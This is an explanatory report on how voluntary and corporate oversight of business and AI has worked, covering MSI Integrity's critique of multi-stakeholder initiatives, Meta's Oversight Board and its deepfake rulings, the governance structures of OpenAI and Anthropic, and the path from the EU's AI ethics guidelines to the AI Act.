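MSI Integrity wants governments to treat an initiative's existence as a warning of a gap in the law, and to fill that gap with binding rules. It adds that a company's membership should not necessarily count as evidence of human rights due diligence. Initiatives could still spread good ideas, test new practices and bring opponents together. They can also achieve good results while companies want to improve, but can do little once companies no longer want to.

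MSI Integrity sees more promise in private schemes that workers themselves design and that include legally enforceable standards. It also blames the structure of corporations, which answer to shareholders rather than to workers or affected communities, and since 2020 it has focused on alternative forms of ownership. Its argument about corporate structure goes well beyond the data, because counts of board seats and complaint procedures can reveal weaknesses in the initiatives but not whether a different kind of company would treat people better.

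### The case against burying the initiatives

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, where MSI Integrity began, published a reply by Bennett Freeman, who co-founded GNI and had helped lead three of the other initiatives. He thought it was premature to declare multi-stakeholder initiatives unfit for purpose. He argued that their founders had given each a limited task and intended them to supplement governments that could not or would not act, so it was unfair to judge them as if they had promised to replace the law.

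Freeman acknowledged serious faults. The Fair Labor Association, which covers clothing and farming, had no trade unions on its board, and the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, for oil and mining companies, lacked transparency and accountability. He also conceded that the initiatives' benefits are hard to demonstrate, especially when success means that an abuse did not happen. If GNI's advice persuades a company to refuse a request for a dissident's emails, for example, the dissident may never know.

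ISEAL, an association of standards bodies, published a second reply, *Response to MSI Integrity report*. In it, ISEAL criticises MSI Integrity for saying too little about the differences between initiatives, and points to a website with more than 700 studies of sustainability standards and similar schemes. But many of the benefits that ISEAL mentions, such as higher profits for small farmers and more tree cover, are not human rights protections. ISEAL also accepts that standards can do only so much to protect human rights and do not replace public regulation. The two sides are therefore closer on the need for binding law than the titles of their publications suggest.

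Some criticism of the method predates the 2020 report. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Mapping the Landscape of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (2017) welcomed the database but noted that a complaint mechanism might exist only on paper. An initiative with a small budget might do useful work without publishing records, and informal contacts might achieve more than formal procedures. The database also gave its categories equal weight without proof that they mattered equally.

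The conclusion that the "grand experiment has failed" is also limited because MSI Integrity did not compare the initiatives' members with similar companies outside them. Child labour on a certified cocoa farm shows that certification did not prevent it there, but there might have been more of it without certification. MSI Integrity did consult systematic reviews by other researchers, which found few benefits for affected people, mostly confined to particular settings.

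Second, an initiative that has never measured its effects may have good ones, bad ones or none. MSI Integrity answers that anyone who assures the public that companies meet a standard should publish enough evidence for outsiders to check that claim. This argument gives governments a good reason not to rely on an untested initiative, but it does not show that the initiative has failed.

### Later evidence on complaints

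Harrison and Wielga (2023), in *Grievance Mechanisms in Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, supplied some of the missing evidence by asking what complainants had obtained. They identified 26 initiatives with complaint mechanisms, but 20 had published nothing about any claims. They studied the other six and interviewed complainants where they could.

At the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, most complaints that reached a decision failed. When one succeeded, the company usually left or the Roundtable suspended it. Two companies resigned, and two sold the disputed plantation to a non-member. The Forest Stewardship Council upheld six complaints and expelled the company each time, though it later readmitted one that had reformed. Expulsion protects an initiative's reputation but ends its power to make the company compensate anyone.

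The Fair Labor Association did better. It found violations in 25 cases. Complainants and other informants confirmed some form of remedy in 11 of them and no remedy in eight. For the remaining six, Harrison and Wielga had only the association's own account. In one case, a Guatemalan factory had closed and reportedly paid its workers less than 10% of what it owed them. After the association and others intervened, the brands Gap and Hanesbrands made payments that reportedly came to nearly half the total due. The workers received nothing for the time they spent waiting, but without the initiative they might have received much less.

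The Bangladesh Accord, a safety agreement that followed the Rana Plaza collapse, received 2,034 complaints in about five years, far more than any of the other five. Its staff advertised the complaint telephone number at meetings of each factory's entire workforce. Unlike the others, the Accord placed legally binding obligations on companies, and researchers generally regard it as the most effective of the six. But many complaints fell outside its scope because it dealt only with health and safety.

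These results suggest that initiatives sometimes provide a remedy, but that people cannot count on one. The six were unusually open about their cases, so the other 20 may well have done worse. Three of the six said they had reformed their procedures to match the criteria in Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles, but Harrison and Wielga found no sign that the criteria had led to better outcomes for complainants.

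Evidence comparing certified and uncertified producers is mixed. Researchers at SPERI, the University of Sheffield's political economy institute, studied tea and cocoa plantations and found strikingly similar patterns of exploitation on certified and uncertified ones. *Goodness Guaranteed*, by the Dutch research organisation SOMO, describes generally better conditions at certified companies in Kenya and Indonesia. Neither result settles whether certification improves conditions, since better-run farms may be more likely to seek it. SOMO also found that workers on 70 certified farms in 13 countries still complained of low wages, discrimination and other violations, so even a real improvement can leave people without basic protection.

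### What carries over to AI

GNI is the only technology body among the forty, so MSI Integrity's percentages describe farms, factories and mines far more than AI companies. The percentages do not cover the Partnership on AI, though its main activities are learning and dialogue, which MSI Integrity thinks such bodies do well.

The problem of companies leaving also applies to AI initiatives because it does not depend on the industry. A palm oil company can resign to avoid returning land, and some telecom operators have left GNI.

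The findings on factory inspections apply only partly to GNI. Unannounced visits and interpreters for workers matter less for GNI's assessors, who work mainly with documents and company staff. But like many factory auditors, they are paid by the company they assess.

Giving affected people a seat on the board is harder in technology. MSI Integrity acknowledges that a body concerned with free expression online affects a huge number of people, and suggests focusing on those with the most to lose, such as people in repressive states whose email accounts a company might hand over. For recruitment software, a body could start with applicants from the groups that the software is most likely to reject wrongly.

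Complaints about AI may also be harder to collect. The Bangladesh Accord could reach workers by going to their factory, and the Fair Labor Association usually heard from trade unions. Rejected job applicants have no common workplace, and people may not recognise that an AI system has harmed them. Receiving few complaints would therefore not show that little was wrong. Bonsucro, the sugar cane initiative, had dealt with one complaint when Harrison and Wielga studied it, although the industry was known for severe and persistent abuses.

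## Oversight bodies set up by a single company

Meta created and funds the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review the company's decisions to remove posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads or leave them up. Unlike the Global Network Initiative (GNI) or the Partnership on AI, the board has no member companies. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals and decided 65 cases.

Other companies have brought outsiders into their governance in different ways. Google appointed a council to advise it on AI ethics in 2019 and closed it nine days later. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote a public mission into their corporate structures and gave certain directors or trustees the job of protecting it.

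### Google's advisory council

Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Google chose all eight members, including the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the former diplomat William Burns and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who distinguishes hard from soft ethics. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss difficult questions under Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary. Walker did not mention any power for the council to stop a project or any duty for Google to respond to its advice.

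Two appointments caused protests. As MIT Technology Review reported, Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had objected to military work a year earlier. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Fortune (2019) reported that on 1 April employees published an open letter calling for her removal because of views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". According to Common Dreams (2019), nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside experts and campaigners signed it. Acquisti withdrew from the council. On 4 April Google ended the council, apparently before its first meeting, saying it could not "function as we wanted" in "the current environment".

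Google had said it wanted diverse perspectives, and there is a case for including conservatives in a group that advises on technology used by people of all political views. The signatories thought this did not justify including someone they considered hostile to minorities. Google had no agreed procedure for settling the dispute. The Partnership on AI's bylaws reserve half the board seats for non-profits, whereas Google had picked eight individuals and had to defend each choice itself. Google could have replaced one member, but it closed the whole council, and the remaining members had no power to stop it.

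### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the Board in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and severe criticism of its failure to deal with hate speech in Myanmar. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its own five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (2025), describes protections that Google's council lacked. Members serve fixed terms under their own leadership. Meta pays the Board's budget into an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back in response to a ruling, though it can decide not to add more.

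A user who has unsuccessfully appealed to Meta can then appeal to the Board. Meta can also refer cases, but the Board selects the ones it hears. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists three kinds of ruling:

- A standard decision examines a post in depth and includes recommendations.
- A summary decision deals with a post on which Meta changed its mind after the Board had selected the case.
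- An expedited decision deals with an urgent case, within 30 days.

The Board applies Meta's content rules, but also examines whether those rules and their enforcement are compatible with international human rights law. To do this, it uses the test that courts apply when deciding whether a state's interference with a right is justified. The Board admits that applying duties designed for states to a company takes "a degree of interpretation and imagination".

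The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts are binding because Meta agreed to this in the Board's charter. No statute requires Meta to obey them, though the Board says the company always has. Meta may reject the Board's policy recommendations but must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

Critics objected to this division of powers before the Board had heard a case. In July 2020, ten campaign groups urged the Board's US members to demand real authority or resign (Accountable Tech, *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter*). They cited Facebook's own civil rights auditors, who had found that the Board's jurisdiction was too narrow for a meaningful review of election content.

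### The altered video of President Biden

A ruling on a single post can lead to a change of policy, as a case about an altered video of President Joe Biden shows. The original footage showed him placing an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's shirt, where she had indicated, and kissing her on the cheek. Someone edited it so that he appeared to touch her chest inappropriately, and the caption called him a "sick pedophile". Meta left the video on Facebook, and a user appealed.

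In February 2024 the Oversight Board agreed that the video could stay up. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only videos made with AI, and only those in which people appeared to say things they had not said. The Biden video met neither condition. But the Board also called the rule "incoherent", according to Axios' *Oversight board urges Meta to revise its policy on manipulated media* (2024), and made three recommendations:

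1. Extend the rule to audio, to things people appear to do, and to content altered without AI.
2. State which harms the rule is meant to prevent, such as interference with the right to vote, so that it has a legitimate aim.
3. Label manipulated media that breaks no other rule instead of removing it, so that the restriction is proportionate.

Meta published a point-by-point reply in *Altered Video of President Biden* and marked all three recommendations as "Implementing in Full". In May 2024 it began adding a "Made with AI" label to content when it detected technical markers of AI or the uploader disclosed using AI. From that July, it planned to stop removing content solely under the old rule. The label also appeared on photographs that people had only retouched with AI tools, so Meta changed the wording to "AI info", as an update to *Our Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated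 Media* explains.

The Board deserves some of the credit, since Meta explicitly adopted its argument for labels over removal. But Meta had begun reviewing the rule in spring 2023, before the Board took the case. It had also consulted more than 120 stakeholders and surveyed more than 23,000 people, 82% of whom favoured warning labels for AI-generated content showing people saying things they did not say. Meta might well have introduced labels anyway, perhaps later or in a different form.

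The new system might not have labelled the Biden video. Its editor did not use AI, so the video should not have triggered the ordinary label. Meta could give altered content a more prominent label only if it saw a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. Meta nevertheless counted the first recommendation, to disregard how content was altered, as fully implemented.

Meta also told the Board that over 29 days in October 2024, users viewed more than 360 million pieces of labelled content on Facebook and clicked on the labels of about 6 million. On Instagram, the figures were 330 million and 13 million. These figures show that Meta applied labels on a very large scale, but not how much deceptive content went unlabelled or whether the labels prevented anyone from being misled.

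### Later rulings on deepfakes

Two later cases exposed gaps in the labelling. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views and six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. When the Board took up the case, Meta said the video did not need a label. After the Board asked about the accounts behind the page, Meta disabled three of them and removed the page, including the video.

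In March 2026 the Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* found that Meta should have applied its "High Risk AI" label. For video, Meta relied on uploaders to disclose that they had used AI or on staff to refer the post to a specialist team. Staff rarely did so, and uploaders who want to deceive are unlikely to disclose their use of AI. The ruling came about nine months after a 12-day war, so it could help only in later conflicts. The campaign group WITNESS, whose analysis the Board cited, welcomed the decision but noted that Meta could reject its seven recommendations.

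The second video, posted in November 2025, showed a Labour councillor in Scotland apparently excusing rape by refugees. She reported it as bullying, and another person reported it too. No human reviewed either report or the appeals that followed. The other person then appealed to the Board, which ordered Meta to remove the video in September 2026.

The fake was removed after ten months, but the Board did not base its order on the harm to the councillor. *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* explains that Meta's bullying rules give public figures less protection than private individuals. The majority ordered the removal because the video accused refugees as a group of serious crimes. A minority thought that the video attacked the politician's supposed views and that Meta should have left it up as political speech. *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally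 inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Board also ordered the removal of a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner and made nine recommendations in all.

### How many people the Board helps

The Board issued 65 decisions in 2024, roughly one for every 8,600 appeals it received that year. The Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) lists 32 standard, 2 expedited and 31 summary decisions. In the summary decisions, nearly half of the total, Meta had reversed itself after the Board drew attention to the post. This is good for those users, but suggests that many of the appeals the Board never selects also concern simple mistakes.

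Far more people benefit from the Board's recommendations. On its advice, Meta now lets users who break certain rules for the first time complete a short educational exercise instead of receiving a strike, a penalty that can lead to account restrictions. In three months of early 2025, nearly 3 million users began the exercise and more than 80% finished it. The Board also persuaded Meta to relax its near-automatic removal of posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to people Meta had listed as dangerous. The number of widely viewed posts containing the word then rose by 19.5%. This before-and-after comparison does not establish that the policy change caused the rise, and events in the Middle East may account for part of it.

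It is hard to tell how many of the Board's recommendations Meta has carried out, because the published totals combine completed work with other responses. In August 2025 the Board put the figure at 74% of 317 recommendations, including work in progress and work that Meta said it was already doing. In its five-year review, the Board later wrote, without this qualification, that Meta "has implemented 75%". Meta's own figure, in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, is 80% of 326, including recommendations whose feasibility it has only promised to explore. All three figures are therefore upper limits on what Meta has finished.

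After the 2022 election in Brazil, the Board asked Meta to create a framework for evaluating its election work and to share the results. Meta said in June 2025 that it had done so. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still published no measures of how well its enforcement worked. Meta had just removed an Instagram account of the "No Kings" protest movement before the US midterm elections and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The Board considered both actions mistakes.

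### The Board's standing in 2026

In January 2025 Meta announced the largest change to its content policies since the Board began work. It ended independent fact-checking in the United States in favour of Community Notes, which users write, and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. The Board could not veto or delay these changes and could only respond afterwards. Its first decisions to reflect them covered 11 user appeals, according to MLex's *Meta's policy changes reflected in new user appeal cases, Oversight Board says*.

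The change also weakened an earlier concession. In its reply to the Biden recommendations, Meta had said that its network of nearly 100 fact-checkers would be one of the protections remaining after it stopped removing manipulated media. Less than a year later, it announced that it would end this fact-checking in the United States, where the case arose.

Meta asked its Oversight Board for advice before extending Community Notes to other countries. In September 2026, it planned a test in 16 Latin American countries, FinanzNachrichten (2026) reported. The Board saw advantages for free expression but warned against abolishing independent fact-checks. Meta has also widened the Board's role. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) announced the Board's first review of how Meta disables whole accounts. By June 2026, the Board had raised "serious questions" about due process, according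 to *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (MediaPost, 2026).

The Board's funding is less secure than its legal form suggests. Meta committed $130 million at the launch and $150 million in 2022, according to Shopifreaks (2026). In May 2026 it extended funding through 2028 with another $13 million, a figure that MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* attributes to Reuters. These sums cover different periods and are not directly comparable, but Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, which relies on unnamed sources, also describes a significant cut in 2026, plans for further cuts, and a warning to members that funding may stop after 2028. Its sources said Meta was referring fewer cases, while the Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that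 the company had renewed its promise to refer difficult ones.

The trust protects the Board from punishment for a particular ruling, but not from its only funder gradually losing interest. No other platform has joined the Board or created an equivalent, so the Board has no other source of cases or income. However, Platformer has reported talk of a new entity that would work for other companies.

### Companies with a public mission

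OpenAI and Anthropic have changed who controls the company itself, rather than setting up a body outside it as Google did with its council and Meta with its Board. Both are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

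Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. They can select and remove a growing share of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. In principle, a board with a majority chosen by the trust could delay a profitable product that it considered dangerous, and investors could not simply vote the board out.

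OpenAI's history shows what may happen when directors use such powers. It began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and later created a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days because OpenAI's staff and its main investor, Microsoft, wanted him back. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the company could not operate without its staff and Microsoft. The *Harvard Law Review* (2025) took the episode as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially from its original commitments.

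On 19 November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the industry, published the most direct study of whether these structures work. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compared Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all say they want to benefit humanity but have different legal forms. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a conventional for-profit corporation. OpenAI moved from a non-profit to a capped-profit company and then to a public benefit corporation, while Anthropic combines that last form with its trust. If legal structure mattered greatly, the companies should have behaved differently in line with those differences.

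Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, found instead that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. She attributes this mainly to the cost of AI. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and a company that needs new capital has to satisfy investors. She expects the pressure to increase as companies sell shares to the public. But in her summary of the study, she also sees an opportunity in this, because securities law requires listed companies to disclose more, and campaigners can buy shares and challenge the management. None of the three companies appears to have replied publicly in the two weeks after publication.

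A comparison of three companies cannot isolate the effect of legal form, because the companies also differ in age, wealth and products. Outsiders also cannot easily see projects that directors quietly stopped. The study makes a good case that a company's legal form does not guarantee that it will follow its mission, but it is weaker evidence that the form has no effect.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, a July 2026 opinion article in The Wall Street Journal, Jesse Fried warned investors of the opposite problem, that directors who may own little or no stock control both companies and may sacrifice profits to the mission. He compared them with the independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whom its owner, Unilever, could not remove. Fried and Lévesque disagree about whether such directors will resist financial pressure, but Fried also doubts that they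 will benefit humanity. Neither the trust nor the public benefit form makes directors answerable to people harmed by AI systems.

### The five questions

| Question | Google's council | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Google, in its AI Principles | Meta writes the content rules, and the Board tests them against human rights law | The company, in its founding documents |
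| Is it precise enough to be breached? | Only in part, because Google weighed benefits against risks | Usually, for a single post | Hardly, because "benefit humanity" contains no test |
| Who checks? | Nobody, since the council closed and could only have advised | The Board, in the few cases it selects | The company's directors and, at Anthropic, the trustees who appoint some of them |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Meta must correct the post but can refuse to change the policy | Directors can replace managers, and shareholders may sue |
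| What can an injured person obtain? | Nothing | Removal, restoration or labelling of a post | Nothing, unless she is also a shareholder |

Public authorities have some influence over OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee non-profits, and Newsday reported that they scrutinised its plans to restructure. Their power to do so comes from charity law rather than from the company's choice of structure. BasisPoint Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls public benefit status "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing", partly because it sets no measurable standard and lets only shareholders sue.

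Of the three designs, only the Board has given individuals a remedy. It publishes its reasons and, in line with Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles, judges outcomes against international human rights standards. But Meta decides which kinds of decision users can appeal, supplies much of the evidence and can rewrite the rules that the Board applies. The Board also cannot award compensation. If the Scottish councillor lost her seat because of a deepfake, removing the deepfake would not give her the seat back or compensate her for losing it.

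The EU's Digital Services Act gives users another route by letting them take disputes with platforms to certified bodies outside the courts. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, counts more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, more than half of them eligible for review. Platforms must engage with the process in good faith but need not follow the decisions, and the centre was still pressing them to say consistently whether they had followed them. A Facebook user in the EU can instead turn to the Oversight Board, whose rulings Meta carries out, but the Board will almost certainly not select her case.

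## From the EU's expert group on AI ethics to the AI Act

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it for ethics guidelines. The group brought companies, academics and campaigners together, as the Partnership on AI does, but it advised an institution that could propose laws. The group published voluntary guidelines in April 2019. Five years later the EU adopted the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and regulates many others, with heavy fines for breaches.

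Industry still has a large role in implementing the Act. A committee with many company representatives is writing the technical standards, and the delay in finishing them helped persuade legislators to postpone the main duties for high-risk AI until December 2027.

### The group and its guidelines

The group had 52 members: 23 from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. These figures come from *AI at the service of society* (2019), a presentation at the European Parliament by Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the group. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta count 26 members from industry, half the group, because they include lobbying associations. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, which also had an employee in the group.

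Some academics also had ties to industry. Luciano Floridi (2019) disclosed in an article about the guidelines that Google Europe, another member, had funded some of his research. We cannot tell from such ties how anyone argued, but civil society was clearly the smallest of the three groups.

AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published in December 2018, derived ethical principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and assumed that developers would obey existing law. According to the draft, the guidelines were not legally binding, and the group did not intend them to replace or deter regulation.

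The final version has four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It turns them into seven requirements, which cover human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. A list of questions helps developers check their own systems. Klöver and Fanta found the text "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes. It asks developers, for instance, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they build a system. But no one checks whether they do, and a developer who ignores the guidelines faces no penalty.

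### How the red lines disappeared

The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define red lines. After several workshops, they proposed four areas that should be off limits: research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

According to Klöver and Fanta, industry representatives then pressed the group to delete the term. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology association DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

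Comparing the draft with the final text supports part of this account. In the draft, the group wrote that citizens should "never be subject to systematic scoring by government". In the corresponding passage of the final text, it warned only that AI could harm citizens' rights and that these rights need protection. The group kept scoring, identification, covert systems and autonomous weapons as examples of "critical concerns". It also kept two firmer statements. The first is that some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be balanced against other interests. The second is that a developer should not proceed when no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, although the developer decides when that is the case.

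The texts do not show who demanded the changes, and Metzinger and Pachl were both on the losing side. Industry was not united, since Bergmann worked for a company. The academics Virginia Dignum and Floridi threatened to leave the group over a different section, on long-term risks such as artificial consciousness, which was reduced to a footnote.

In November 2018 the expert group suspended its discussion of legislation because it feared that the guidelines would be late. This fits Metzinger's charge of ethics washing, but it delayed only an advisory group's discussion, by some months, and is far from proof that the guidelines delayed the AI Act.

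In extracts from a newspaper article, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. He objected to the term "trustworthy AI", arguing that only people can be trustworthy and that reliable AI would make a dishonest company more effective at behaving badly. He thought that, realistically, only the next European Commission could draw convincing red lines.

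### What other members thought

In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl called the guidelines "a breakthrough" because such a diverse group had agreed on them. Three civil society members also supported them: BEUC, Access Now and the consumer standards body ANEC. But in a joint statement, Access Now's *AI ethics guidance a first step* (2019), the three insisted that people needed tangible rights. Pachl wanted answers to questions that no guideline could settle, such as who is liable when several companies contributed to a harm.

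The members therefore disagreed more about what should follow the text than about the text itself. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar who coordinated the group's work, presented the guidelines as one stage in a longer search for suitable ways to govern AI.

In its second report, in June 2019, the group moved towards binding rules by recommending a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The Commission published a White Paper on AI regulation in February 2020, which disappointed many of the group's members. Two of them, Mark Coeckelbergh and Metzinger, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

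The group's guidelines prepared the way for the AI Act, which turned several of their requirements, including human oversight, robustness and transparency, into legal duties for high-risk AI. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most initiatives elsewhere still consisted of guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The EU's move from guidelines to binding law was therefore a political choice that others had not made.

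### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains the red lines. It was one of the most disputed provisions, according to García Majado (2025), in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, because it had to balance fundamental rights against innovation. The version adopted in 2024 bans eight practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
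- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people on their behaviour or characteristics, if this leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
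- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public spaces for law enforcement, with exceptions

Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans are specific enough that a company can be found to have broken them, but several depend on judging whether a practice is harmful or justified. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that each case needs its own assessment.

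The four areas that Metzinger and Bergmann wanted to put off limits fared very differently.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | None, because the Act excludes AI used solely for military purposes |
| Scoring of citizens | A ban that covers companies as well as governments, but only for scores with certain harmful effects |
| Identification by facial recognition | A ban on live use for law enforcement, with three exceptions |
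| Disguised AI systems | A duty to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |

### Facial recognition in public spaces

While legislators were negotiating the Act, rights groups also called for a full ban on remote biometric identification, including facial recognition, in publicly accessible spaces. The ban proposed in their joint statement, Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People's Rights* (2023), would have applied to everyone, "without exception", and to recordings as well as live images.

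The ban in Article 5 covers only law enforcement and only live identification. A shop that wants to scan its customers' faces must look to data protection law, which generally forbids this but has exceptions of its own. The police may use live identification when it is strictly necessary for one of three aims:

1. searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
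2. preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
3. finding a person suspected of one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

A member state must first pass a law that allows such use, and it may choose not to. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain approval from a court or an independent authority. In an urgent case they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They may look only for specific people, and no one may make a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based on the match alone.

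This resembles the ordinary test for interfering with a human right, which requires a legal basis, a legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality, rather than the red line that the rights groups intended. Its defenders can argue that a ban without exceptions would stop the police from using the system to look for a kidnapped child. The groups object to the effect on people who are not suspects. The system has to scan everyone in a crowd to find one person, and cameras installed for rare emergencies remain in place afterwards.

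The Act treats identifying people from recordings as high-risk but does not forbid it. Police who search recordings for a suspect will need approval, which they can request up to 48 hours after they begin, and they may not search indiscriminately. But these conditions have been postponed until December 2027, so until then people must rely on other laws for protection against such searches.

### Impact assessments, complaints and explanations

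High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment, education, credit scoring, welfare, policing and migration. Article 27 requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using them. The organisation describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, who may be affected, which harms they could suffer, how people will supervise the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

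Human rights due diligence under the UN Guiding Principles applies to all companies, whereas Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses recruitment software does not have to do one. Article 27 does not require organisations to consult the people affected, and no authority has to approve the assessment before the system is used.

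Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has breached the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Data protection law gives complainants stronger rights, because they can go to court if the data protection authority fails to deal with their complaint.

Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation from the organisation that made a decision about her. It applies if the decision relied on certain high-risk systems, significantly affects her and, in her view, harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could help a rejected job applicant find out whether the software ranked her low because of a gap in her CV, but Article 86 does not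 oblige the employer to reconsider.

Public authorities collect the fines under the Act, and injured people must seek compensation under other laws. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to make claims over AI easier to prove, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. In Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), rights groups compared the final text with their earlier demands, including redress. They welcomed a duty to make high-risk systems accessible to disabled people but wanted it to cover lower-risk systems too.

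### Who writes the technical standards

Under the Act, a company that sells recruitment software will have to examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Act does not specify which groups to compare or how large a difference is acceptable. The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out such details in European standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, started work in June 2021.

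Companies do not have to use these standards, but following them can bring a "presumption of conformity". Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities assume that a system that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes this incentive as impractical for most firms to ignore. A maker of biometric systems that has applied the standards can also assess its own product, but otherwise must go to an outside body. Developers of recruitment software assess their own products whether or not they apply the standards.

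A weak standard could leave people with less protection than the wording of the Act suggests. If the standard on bias required a company only to document its tests, the company could record a large difference between men and women and still be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

This makes the membership of JTC 21 important. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members in January 2025 (*Setting the rules of their own game*, 2025). According to Kroet (*Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, 2025), 55% of them represented companies or consultancies. The Observatory found 23 from universities (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%). Its *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that corporations are writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors.

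The committee publishes no list of participants, so the Observatory counted only the people it could identify and may have missed others. Its count also does not show who persuaded whom. Delegates work through national standards bodies, which cast the votes. Companies know how their systems work, and a standard written without them might be impossible to apply. Still, attending technical meetings for years takes time and money that few rights groups have.

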